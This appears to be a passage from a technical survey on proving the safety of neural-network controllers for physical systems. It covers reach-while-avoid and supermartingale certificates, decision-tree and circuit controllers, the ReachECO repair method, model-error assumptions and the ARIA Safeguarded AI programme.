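Controllers of several sizes were first trained with PPO and simulated 4,000 times each. Those with two layers of 16, 32 or 64 units docked in every run, but this training did not reliably make them safe. They obeyed the speed limit in 30%, 5% and 100% of runs respectively.

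To prove both, Mandal and colleagues used a *reach-while-avoid* certificate, which combines the ideas of Lyapunov and barrier functions. With two thresholds $\beta < \alpha$ and a small positive number $\epsilon$, it has to satisfy

- $V(x) \le \beta$ in every starting state,
- $V(x) \ge \alpha$ in every unsafe state,
- $V(g(x)) \le V(x) - \epsilon$ in every state outside the goal where $V(x) \le \beta$.

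From any starting state, $V$ stays at or below $\beta$ until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. Since $V$ has a minimum, it cannot keep falling by $\epsilon$ forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal. The proof sets only a very loose limit on how long this takes. Mandal and colleagues used $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, so a fall from 1 to 0 could take ten million steps, although simulated spacecraft usually docked in 50 to 60.

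The controller had two layers of 20 units and the certificate had two layers of 30. Both trained together in the counterexample loop, with Marabou, an exact solver, as the verifier. When Marabou found a counterexample, the software also added nearby states so that training would correct the whole neighbourhood.

Two changes made the loop work. The first, *filtering*, fixes the certificate's value in advance for all goal and unsafe states, so the network only has to learn its values for the other states. With starting positions up to 2 m from the target in each direction, all five attempts with filtering succeeded within the 12-hour limit, and none of the five without it did. At 3 m, two of five attempts with filtering succeeded, and at 4 m none did.

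Mandal and colleagues then extended the range through *composition*. They first trained a controller and certificate for a small area around the target. Each later controller covers a larger area, but it only has to bring the spacecraft to a state where the previous certificate applies. The previous controller then takes over, and this repeats until the spacecraft reaches the docking area. Each network therefore has a shorter and simpler task, and the software verifies each one separately. In a little over nine hours, five stages covered starting positions up to 11 m away in each direction, an area 13 times as large as a single certificate could cover. All five attempts at the last stage succeeded.

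The result still covers much less than the original problem, which allows starts up to 150 m away. To make the controller easier to verify, the researchers also cut its layers from 256 units to 20, removed the speed and the speed limit from its inputs, and changed the reward to discourage spiral approaches.

In a follow-up, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) instead proved docking by *k-induction*, which checks what happens over any $k$ consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. Several methods based on reachable sets gave no useful guarantee, although Kresse and colleagues later succeeded with such sets. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) has since adapted the docking problem to test a conventional linear controller with a neural correction.

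### Random disturbances

If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no controller can rule out a crash completely, and the certificate has to bound the probability instead. A *supermartingale* certificate is a function $V \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average anywhere else:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \le V(x_k)$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $V(x_0)$. If we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, the average of $V$ over all runs never rises above $V(x_0)$. Since $V$ is at least 1 for runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 for the others, the fraction of runs that become unsafe cannot exceed $V(x_0)$.

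For example, suppose a robot is $d$ steps from the edge of a cliff. At each moment it moves one step away with probability 0.75, and a gust pushes it one step closer with probability 0.25. Let $V = (1/3)^d$, which equals 1 at the edge. Its average after one move is

$$0.75\left(\tfrac13\right)^{d+1} + 0.25\left(\tfrac13\right)^{d-1} = \left(\tfrac13\right)^{d}$$

so $V$ is a valid certificate. From five steps away, the probability of ever falling is at most $1/243$, or 0.4%. This covers unlimited time, unlike a limit on the risk of each step, because the robot tends to drift away from the edge.

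The function $(1/2)^d$ is also a valid certificate, but its bound is 3.1%, nearly eight times the true risk. A flexible function can therefore give a much better bound, which is one reason to use a neural network. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains such networks and uses the largest value of $V$ over the starting states as a bound for all of them. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to continuous time and bounds the probability that a system reaches a target while avoiding danger and then stays in the target. Its examples include systems with neural controllers.

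The value function learned by reinforcement learning may already be close to a certificate. Suppose a controller earns a reward of 1 for every step in a goal region, which it never leaves after entering, and 0 elsewhere. Its value function, the expected discounted reward, rises on average as the system approaches the goal. Subtracting it from its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, gives a function that falls on average until the system arrives. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues prove a general version of this for rules written in temporal logic. Their result applies to controllers that already satisfy the rule with probability 1, under conditions such as a limit on the expected arrival time. They tested it on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly. A neural estimate of the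 value would contain errors, so a verifier would still have to check it.

### A failed search proves nothing

A valid certificate proves that the system is safe, but the search for one can fail even when the system is safe. The rotating system from the start of this section always converges, but some reasonable choices of $V$ fail. If $V$ is the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, the step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.15, 0) raises $V$ from 0.9 to 1.15, which violates the condition. This happens because the level sets of $V$ are squares, and a square rotated by 45° sticks out of the original even after shrinking by 10%.

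Only a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state shows that a controller is unsafe. FOSSIL, for example, failed in three of ten runs on a six-variable system that three other tools proved safe every time. A counterexample from the learner–verifier loop is usually just a state where the certificate's value changes in the wrong direction, and retraining the certificate may fix it.

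## Controllers simple enough to read and repair

The methods above start with an ordinary neural network and look for a proof that it is safe. The controller can instead take a simpler form, such as a decision tree or a lookup table, that people can read and verifiers can check. If a proof fails, the decision that needs changing is also easier to find.

### Decision trees copied from a network

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the wall less than 40 m away?", and each path through the questions ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a neural network first and made a tree imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats three steps:

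1. Run the current tree (in the first round, the network itself) and collect the states it visits.
2. Record the action that the network would take in each of those states.
3. Fit a new tree to all the data so far, sampling each state in proportion to $V(x) - \min_u Q(x,u)$.

Here $V(x)$ is the network's estimate of the total reward from state $x$, and $Q(x,u)$ is its estimate if the first action is $u$. The difference between $V(x)$ and the lowest $Q(x,u)$ is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. For a car far from the wall, this difference is close to zero because the car can correct a bad action later, but it is large at the last moment when the car can still brake in time. On the video game Pong, this weighting produced a perfect player with 769 nodes, while the same method without it needed 7,967.

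A 31-node decision tree copied from a neural network played a simplified, one-player version of Pong perfectly in 50 test games. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found the region of the tree responsible, added one node at the top with a safer action, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, so the copying had introduced the flaw. Because the tree and the network can behave differently, a proof about the tree does not cover the network.

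They also proved a three-node tree safe on a cart-pole task, but only for ten steps and with simplified dynamics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) later tried to verify six tree controllers with near-perfect scores on a standard cart-pole task, three of them built with VIPER. All six passed verification for ten steps, but none passed for 200. One of the VIPER trees did fail within 200 steps, but from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

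### One fixed action per cell

Each path through a simple tree leads to a box of states that share one action. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives a neural network the same property by adding a first layer that rounds the state. With intervals of width 0.1, the layer replaces the state (0.35, 0.25) with the cell from 0.3 to 0.4 in the first variable and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. The rest of the network receives the same input for every state in the cell, so it outputs the same action. The verifier can find that action by running the network once on any state in the cell, without bounding activations or having access to the weights.

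The lane-keeping vehicle from earlier starts between −1 and 1 and has to stay there. A new controller can divide the lane into four cells of width 0.5 and use, in each cell, the action that the old controller would choose at the cell's centre. From left to right, the actions are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. From the rightmost cell, the next state lies between 0.125 and 0.625, and from the cell to its left it lies between −0.125 and 0.375. By symmetry, the vehicle is always between −0.625 and 0.625 after one step, so it never leaves the lane. The cancelling units that spoiled an earlier proof would not affect this one.

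The drawback is coarser control. The old controller brings the vehicle ever closer to the middle, whereas this one leaves it moving back and forth within 0.125 of the middle. Smaller cells reduce this movement but give the verifier more pieces to track. The verifier still has to over-approximate the system's motion.

Tian and colleagues trained 28 such networks on seven tasks with two to six state variables, and their tool, BBReach, proved all of them safe. On ordinary networks of the same sizes, the tool Polar succeeded in 24 cases and Verisig 2.0 in 11 of the 14 it could handle. On a car-following task, BBReach took about 15 seconds for both a small and a much larger network, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds. The rounded networks earned rewards similar to those of the ordinary ones.

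### A controller that is also a circuit

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, go further and remove the network's weights. Their controller computes an action in four stages:

1. It compares each sensor reading with a list of thresholds and stores the results as bits. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 m, a distance of 25 m becomes 1, 1, 0.
2. Two layers of lookup tables process the bits. Each table reads six bits and outputs the bit stored for that combination, so it has $2^6 = 64$ entries.
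3. For each action variable, the controller counts the ones in a group of output bits.
4. A final table converts each count into an action.

Readings that fall between the same thresholds produce the same bits, so this controller also has one fixed action per cell.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such tables, because a stored bit is either 0 or 1 and has no slope. Training therefore uses a substitute gradient estimated from the differences between a table's entries. Training also determines which bits to connect to each table. The finished controller is exactly equivalent to a Boolean circuit, so the verifier can analyse the same function the chip will run.

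On four of five simulated robots, these controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks. On the fifth, the half-cheetah, their median reward was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks. Expanding each layer from 1,024 to 16,384 tables raised the controllers' median to about 10,300. On a small programmable chip, the core of the standard version computes an action in 20 to 30 nanoseconds.

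### How ReachECO repairs a failed proof

ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues introduced in November 2026, takes a cell-based controller that has failed verification and changes its actions until it passes. The name refers to engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers apply to a finished circuit.

Suppose a car is 75 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s. The car can brake at 5 m/s², but its controller, which chooses an action once per second, always holds the speed constant. ReachECO works with boxes of states, but a single starting state is enough to show the method. Assume that every state below lies in a different cell and that full braking is the only repair action.

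1. Forward reachability analysis follows the car to 55, 35 and 15 m. The next step would hit the wall, so the state at 15 m fails.
2. The algorithm looks for a safe continuation from there. Even under full braking the car would cover 17.5 m in the next second, so none exists.
3. It backtracks to 35 m, where it now needs two safe steps. Full braking takes the car to 17.5 m and then to 5 m, so it accepts this repair.
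4. Forward analysis resumes with the changed controller and fails at 5 m, where the car is still moving at 10 m/s.
5. The search finds no sufficient continuation from 5, 17.5 or 35 m. From 55 m, four seconds of full braking stop the car 15 m before the wall, and the repaired controller passes.

The critical decision was at 55 m, two decisions before the one that led directly to the crash. ReachECO also marks a state as unsafe when every available action from it fails, as happened at 15 m. This shortens later searches.

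In a real run, many boxes fail, and their repairs can conflict because each cell has only one action. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it finds for each failure. A constraint solver then chooses one action per cell so that every failure has a safe continuation, preferring actions close to the original ones. If no such choice exists, the algorithm backtracks further. It returns "unknown" if the conflict remains at the starting states.

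The repaired controller is

$$\pi'(x) = \pi(x) + \sum_{q \in Q_r} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q$$

where $Q_r$ is the set of changed cells, $g_q(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. The circuit already computes the threshold bits that identify a cell, so the patch reuses them to look up the correction. Everywhere else it adds zero, which leaves the controller exactly as it was. Changes to cells that the repaired controller no longer reaches, like the one at 35 m, are dropped at the end.

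### Three theorems and their conditions

The first theorem is soundness. If ReachECO returns a controller with a verified horizon, no run from the starting region enters an unsafe state within that horizon, even between decisions. This holds if the computed sets contain everything the real dynamics allow. As in the earlier proofs, a fixed point extends the guarantee to all time, or until the system reaches the goal, on tasks that have one.

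Termination requires finite numbers of starting boxes, cells, repair actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if one exists. The proof's main idea is that each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers. But even the smallest task below, with 6,724 cells and 12 possible actions in each, has about $10^{7256}$ controllers.

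Completeness also requires the search to try every action. ReachECO then returns a controller with a proof if some choice of actions for the same cells avoids all the states it has marked as lost and the verifier's bounds are tight enough to confirm this over the whole horizon. The theorem does not cover safe controllers that need smaller cells or tighter bounds. In the experiments, ReachECO tried only a short list of actions, so the guarantee there covers only repairs that use those actions.

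### Cruise control, docking and a car among obstacles

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on nine controllers and obtained a proof for all of them. The cruise-control row gives averages over five controllers.

| Controller | Cells | Cells changed | Time | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6,724 | 91 | 2 s | 2,434 | 3,861 |
| Docking, first | 689 million | 5 | 15 min | 3.07 | 3.07 |
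| Docking, second | 689 million | 0 | 23 min | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Docking, third | 689 million | 3,309 | 65 min | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| Car among obstacles | 40,000 | 39 | 42 s | – | – |

In cruise control, a car approaches a slower one ahead. The original controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs, and the repaired ones crashed in none. Reward rose because each crash had carried a 2,000-point penalty. The results in the table are for ReachECO with the exact boundary of the recoverable set. When it was given only the definition of a crash and could repair only with full braking, it took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells.

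Marking lost states cut the average run time from 163 to 29 seconds in a smaller version with starting distances up to 30 m and 11 repair actions.

The second docking controller passed without changes. The first had no failures in tests from the starting region but still needed five changes before the proof succeeded, and the third broke a safety rule in 24% of such tests. For the car among obstacles, most searches looked only one step ahead, but 95 of 1,453 had to look two or three. Test runs almost never reach some of the changed cells, so those changes may only compensate for loose bounds.

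### Repair compared with retraining

Kresse and colleagues used cruise control to compare ReachECO with retraining, which changes the whole controller. The first three methods in the table had the exact boundary of the recoverable set. The last, STLGym, continues reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping a distance. Actions range from −1 to 1.

| Method | Controller | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
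|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | circuit | yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Retraining on failures | circuit | yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Retraining on failures | ReLU network | yes | 29 min | 48% | 0.036 |
| STLGym | ReLU network | no | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

The percentages exaggerate the effect of retraining because they count any change larger than a millionth, so the average change is more informative. For the circuits, it was nine times larger with retraining than with ReachECO. But the retrained ReLU network changed no more on average than the circuits repaired with ReachECO, and it had crashed less often than the circuits to begin with.

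König and colleagues show that retraining can work well when a verifier guides it. Their method, VESPA, traces each failure of a decision tree back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs from those states. On a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps in 53 of 60 attempts. Retraining from ordinary starting states succeeded in 46, so much of the benefit came from retraining and checking again.

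On cart-pole, VESPA raised the average proved horizon from 64 steps to at least 93, compared with at least 85 for ordinary retraining. But the average reward fell from 496 to 423, and no tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory. Unlike ReachECO, this kind of retraining is not guaranteed to finish with a safe controller.

A simpler idea is to suppress only the last action before a violation, as some runtime filters do. In the braking example, this would intervene at 15 m, when the car can no longer stop. One-step corrections are enough if the exact recoverable set is known, and with that information ReachECO never had to look further ahead in cruise control. But without reachability analysis, a patch must also cover dangerous cells that the controller never visits. Kresse and colleagues estimate that such a patch would add at least 87,000 lookup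 tables to each docking controller, which has about 6,900. ReachECO's largest patch added 6,400, which still nearly doubled the circuit, so retraining may be better for a very unsafe controller.

### How much a person can still read

A person can follow a decision tree with three nodes, but VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a deep tree's action, but people cannot work through the tree themselves. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a deep tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that one can prune some branches, but not too many, without an immediate loss of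 reward. It measures readability by the number of leaves, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether smaller trees are easier to understand.

The cruise-control controller has two state variables, so an engineer can plot all its cells on one page and see that the repairs lie along the edge of the recoverable set. The docking controller has four variables and 689 million cells, too many to show in one plot. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in the grid method. Verification only has to check the cells the system can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

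A monitor needs less than a person does, because it could store the boxes from a finished proof and just check at each decision whether the current state lies in one of them. If it does, the proof covers the system's behavior from that state up to the verified horizon. The number of boxes then limits legibility, because more boxes take more memory and more time to search.

Even in larger systems, an engineer can see from a circuit's wiring which sensor inputs the controller ignores. Kresse and Lampert found that their humanoid controllers used an average of 275 of 376 inputs, and that the torso's velocity had the most connections. But the wiring does not show which combinations of sensor readings would make the robot fall.

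## When the model differs from the real system

Every hard guarantee described so far is a proof about a model. The proof for the braking car depends on five kinds of assumption, and any of them can be wrong even if the mathematics is right. At 20 m/s, the model gives a stopping distance of 40 m. The table shows how far from the wall the car would need to be if one assumption were slightly wrong.

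| Assumption | What might be true instead | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² | they manage 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Disturbance: the road is level | a slope takes 0.5 m/s² off the braking | 44.4 m |
| Measurement: the sensors are exact | the car is 1 m/s faster and 2 m closer than they report | 46.1 m |
| Timing: the brakes act at once | they act 0.3 s late | 46 m |
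| Safe set: the wall is the only obstacle | a post stands 1.5 m in front of it | 41.5 m |
| All five | all five errors at once | 72.8 m |

Taken separately, the errors add a total of 28 m to the stopping distance, but together they add almost 33 m, because extra speed adds more distance when the brakes are weak.

Unlike the other errors, an error in the safe set can't be corrected with better sensors or a better model of the car. If an engineer forgets to exclude the post from the safe set, the car can hit it even though the proof succeeds and the car behaves as predicted.

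### Models that contain the real behaviour

A model can allow for such errors by predicting a set of next states instead of a single one. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set it predicts for state $x$ and action $u$. The model is *conformant* if the real system always satisfies

$$x_{k+1} \in F(x_k, u_k)$$

If every state in the predicted set is safe, so is the real one, and the usual induction carries over to the real system.

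A conformant model can be crude. A model that specifies only that the car decelerates at 3.5 to 5 m/s² under full braking is conformant if the real deceleration always stays in that range. A detailed simulator that predicts a speed of exactly 17.50 m/s is far more accurate, but it is not conformant if the real car is doing 17.52 m/s.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) build a conformant model of a simulated car's nonlinear equations. They replace the equations with linear ones, then add a box large enough to cover both the disturbance and the largest error the replacement can cause. The linear model's predictions therefore contain every next state that the original equations allow.

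Engineers need experiments to check whether those equations describe a particular car. A single measurement outside the predicted set shows that the model is not conformant, but no number of measurements can prove that it is. Engineers can widen the set to be safer, but this adds conservatism and makes the proofs harder.

### How much disturbance a certificate can absorb

Suppose a Lyapunov function $V$ shrinks by a fraction $\kappa$ at every step in the model, and that disturbances and model errors together add at most $\nu$. Then

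$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k) + \nu$$

and after $k$ steps

$$V(x_k) \le (1-\kappa)^k\,V(x_0) + \frac{\nu}{\kappa}\Big(1-(1-\kappa)^k\Big)$$

The effect of the starting state fades over time, and the bound settles at $\nu/\kappa$, which is 0.25 for $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.05$. A system that starts at $V = 1$ is at or below 0.85 after one step, 0.33 after ten and 0.26 after twenty. At $V = 0.25$, the controller lowers $V$ by 0.05 per step, and the disturbance can raise it by up to the same amount.

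The level of 0.25 has to lie inside the certified region, which restates the earlier condition $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. If the proof covers only states with $V$ up to 0.2, a state on the edge can move to one where $V$ is 0.21, and nobody has checked whether $V$ shrinks from there.

To find $\nu$, an engineer needs a limit on the prediction error and a limit on how steeply $V$ changes. If the predicted state is off by at most 0.025 units and $V$ changes by at most 2 per unit, $\nu$ is $2 \times 0.025 = 0.05$. Doubling the prediction error doubles the final level to 0.5.

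Numerical tolerances have the same effect as a disturbance. Li and colleagues' example code for the verifier α,β-CROWN uses $\kappa = 0.1$ and lets the decrease condition fail by up to $10^{-6}$. The formula then guarantees only that $V$ settles to about $10^{-5}$, not that it reaches zero.

### Gaussian processes

The limit on the prediction error can come from data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, describe a controller that learns about its system without leaving the region where it is known to be safe. They treat the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown error, and estimate this sum with a *Gaussian process*. For each state and action, this statistical method gives a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere.

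The key assumption is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction. This has to hold for all states and actions at once, however many measurements the system has collected. If $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit, its next value is then at most $V(\mu) + L_V\beta\sigma$. The algorithm checks the decrease on a grid of states, essentially by testing whether

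$$V(\mu(x,u)) + L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) \;<\; V(x) - L_\Delta\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point and $L_\Delta$ limits how much the change in $V$ can vary over that distance.

Suppose $V(x) = 1$, the predicted next value is 0.7, the uncertainty term is 0.2 and the grid term is 0.05. The action passes because $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$ is less than $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. If the uncertainty term were twice as large, the sum would be 1.1 and the action would fail, even if it were safe on the real system. More measurements nearby would determine whether it is safe.

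Learning starts from a controller known to be safe in a small region. The algorithm measures the system where the model is most uncertain, using only actions that keep the system in the certified region. It then updates the model and looks for the controller with the largest certified region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every region it certifies is safe on the real system. In an illustrative run, the method reached the largest safe region after 30 measurements. It also improved a neural controller for a simulated inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

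Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, extended the confidence bounds from single steps to whole predicted trajectories. Their controller plans ahead at every step and must be able to end each plan in a known safe set, so it always has a safe action left. They tested it on a pendulum and a cart-pole.

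The probability $1-\delta$ depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, mainly that the dynamics change smoothly. A car that drives from dry road onto ice violates this assumption, so measurements from the dry road don't show how much grip it will have a metre further on. Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume a given Lyapunov function, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls hard to construct in practice. The number of points in their grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

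### Shields from sampled probabilities

*Robust Shielding* covers systems with finitely many safety-relevant states but unknown transition probabilities. The method samples each action in each state many times and computes an interval for the probability of each outcome. It then computes a shield that keeps the risk within a limit even if every probability takes the worst value in its interval.

Suppose a model has 10,000 possible transitions, and we want 95% confidence that the intervals for all their probabilities are correct. If an action never led to a crash in 1,000 samples, its crash probability could still be as high as 1.3%. After 20,000 samples without a crash, the upper limit is 0.06%. A shield that used the observed frequency would treat the crash as impossible in both cases.

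The shield gives the controller a risk budget, which the controller divides among the possible next states before one of them occurs. This avoids the problem in the two-bridge example, which Heck and colleagues used to show that a shield cannot always be both safe and fully permissive. A robot with a total risk limit of 0.5 can assign a budget of 1 to the left bridge and 0 to the right one, and the shield then permits a crossing only on the left. In theory, the shield allows every controller that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. The software used in the experiments instead spreads spare budget evenly, which is simpler but more restrictive.

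The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and the game Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. Every robust shield the software could build met the required safety level, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

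These tests are a weak check on the theorem, because each evaluation used only 15 runs and the streaming tasks required safety with a probability of only 0.5. The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, a 15 by 15 grid with five actions needs 22.5 million samples, including samples of the dangerous actions. Only a simulator can realistically supply that many, and the intervals then describe the simulator rather than the real system.

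### Invariant sets from data

Sampling every state is impossible if the states are continuous, so a method has to generalise from the states it has seen. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) does this by assuming that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The weights are unknown, but the algorithm can estimate what it needs by ordinary least-squares regression on observed transitions.

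The algorithm searches for a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside it for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For each state, it estimates the probability of staying in the set, working backwards from the last step, and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It removes the states whose result is below $1-\epsilon$ and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. A shield can then restrict any learning controller to the actions found safe.

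The guarantee has two probabilities, both of which an engineer chooses. The first, $1-\epsilon$, describes the randomness of the system, and the second, $\eta$, is the confidence that the data were not misleading. Even if the data are good, the risk adds up over time, as it does with per-step guarantees. With $N = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the guaranteed probability for 100 steps is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

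The theorem also applies only to a set chosen before looking at the data, and it requires an independent dataset for each of the $N$ steps. The search for a set reuses data, so Hashimoto and colleagues call its result a "candidate" that must be certified separately. In their numerical experiment, the shield is updated repeatedly during learning, but they state that the theory does not certify these repeated updates.

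### Training against many possible models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw random models from a Gaussian process and require the controller to stay within its cost budget in all of them. If at least one of these models is close enough to the real system, tightening the budget slightly ensures that the controller meets the original budget on the real system.

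If a random model has probability $p$ of being close enough, the number of models needed follows from the same formula as the number of failure-free test runs. When $p$ is 1%, 299 models are enough for 95% confidence. But $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, because a model has to be close in all of them. If $p$ is 10% for one variable, it is one in a million for six, and the method needs about three million models for the same confidence.

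Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers. They report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot. For larger tasks, including some from Safety Gym, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover either.

The method needs a known limit on how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model, and a starting controller that keeps the expected cost within budget for every system within that limit. It then guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. As with other cost budgets, a single episode can still end in a crash.

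### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* is a way to draw conclusions from test runs without a model of the system. Xu and colleagues used it to check a neural controller that steers a simulated car past three obstacles to a target. They had first computed a series of sets from which the car could still reach the target safely, then trained the network to drive from each set towards the middle of the next. This training makes safe behaviour more likely but doesn't prove that the controller is safe, and they considered the available proof methods impractical for so many steps.

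Each test run's score is the total distance by which the car strayed outside a series of safe boxes or missed the target, so a score of zero means the run succeeded. Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting areas, and every run scored zero.

If one more run has its starting state and disturbances drawn in the same way, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to be the worst before anyone sees the results. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so it succeeds with probability at least 99.9%. The simulations for each starting area took less than half a minute of computing time, and the length of the run hardly matters.

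This is much weaker than a worst-case proof. The 99.9% figure is an average over all the sets of 1,000 tests that might have been drawn, so an individual controller can be worse. One that fails in 0.2% of runs, twice the stated rate, has a 14% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

The result also depends on how the disturbances arise. Xu and colleagues drew a new random disturbance at every step, from a range three times as wide as the one in their problem statement. Random pushes tend to cancel out, so this test is less strict than the wide range suggests. The chance that 50 random pushes in a row all point to the same side is less than one in 500 trillion, but a steady crosswind pushes to the same side at every step. A worst-case proof for the same range would cover the crosswind.

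Finally, the runs were simulated, so the guarantee is about the simulator.

### Controllers that see through cameras

Most of the proofs above assume that the controller knows its state, perhaps with a small error. A camera supplies only an image, and a network has to estimate the distance to the wall from it. If the distance estimate is never off by more than 2 m and the speed estimate is never off by more than 1 m/s, a filter can allow for the error. At an estimated 20 m/s, the filter would start full braking at an estimated 46.1 m from the wall, as in the table at the start of this section.

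Those limits are hard to justify. A verifier can bound a network's output when every pixel may change by 1%, but fog, glare or a dirty lens changes an image in ways that no simple set of pixel values describes. The camera-based training method mentioned earlier introduces its sets at an inner layer of the network, so its bounds do not show how much an unusual image could change that layer's values.

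Engineers can measure the errors on test images, but this gives only a statistical limit. If they set the limit at the largest error in 1,000 independent images, the next image's error has up to a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. At 20 images a second, that allows about 72 excessive errors an hour. Fog that spoils one image would also spoil the following ones, so the errors would come in clusters that a filter can't average away.

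One workaround is to prove safety without relying on the camera. The network can steer by camera while a safety filter uses radar, whose distance errors are easier to bound. This works for avoiding a wall, but not for rules that require a camera, such as stopping at a red light.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

At every step, a monitor can also use a conformant model to compute the set of states allowed after the last action and check whether the new measurement lies in that set. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposed such run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence.

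Suppose the model says that full braking slows the car by 4.5 to 5 m/s². After half a second of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be between 17.5 and 17.75 m/s. If the sensor shows 18.5 m/s, the brakes are slowing the car by only 3 m/s², and the proof no longer applies.

The alarm may come too late. If the car begins braking 50 m from the wall, the model predicts that it will stop within 44.4 m, but with the weaker brakes it needs 66.7 m. The monitor detects the fault after half a second, when no action can prevent the crash. To prevent it, the monitor would have to test the brakes earlier, for example by tapping them while the car still has plenty of room. The response to an alarm also must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. The quadrotor described earlier switched to a rescue policy when its model became doubtful, but it still relied on that policy working.

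Some errors never trigger this kind of monitor. If the sensor always overstates the distance by 5 m, the measured distance still shrinks at the expected rate and every measurement fits the model. A second, independent sensor could reveal the error. An obstacle that the designers forgot to exclude from the safe set doesn't contradict the model either. Sensor noise can also mask small faults, so a monitor has to compare predictions with measurements over longer periods to detect them, which delays the alarm further.

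### What ARIA funds

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan included proving safety guarantees for AI in *cyber-physical* systems, where software controls physical processes. ARIA has since dropped the second funding round for these applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, though first-round projects will run to completion. The agency says AI advanced faster than it expected and that its demonstrations would do more good in cybersecurity. It now funds eight projects in that field, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

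The programme's theory area deals most directly with model error. Its aim is a common mathematical language for describing systems, their uncertainties and their safety rules, in which models can "soundly over approximate" the real domain. In June 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed 22 theory projects, and by September ARIA had marked at least seven of them as closed. Those still active included one on certifying AI agents in the world and one on supermartingale certificates, the method used earlier to bound the risk of a robot near a cliff.

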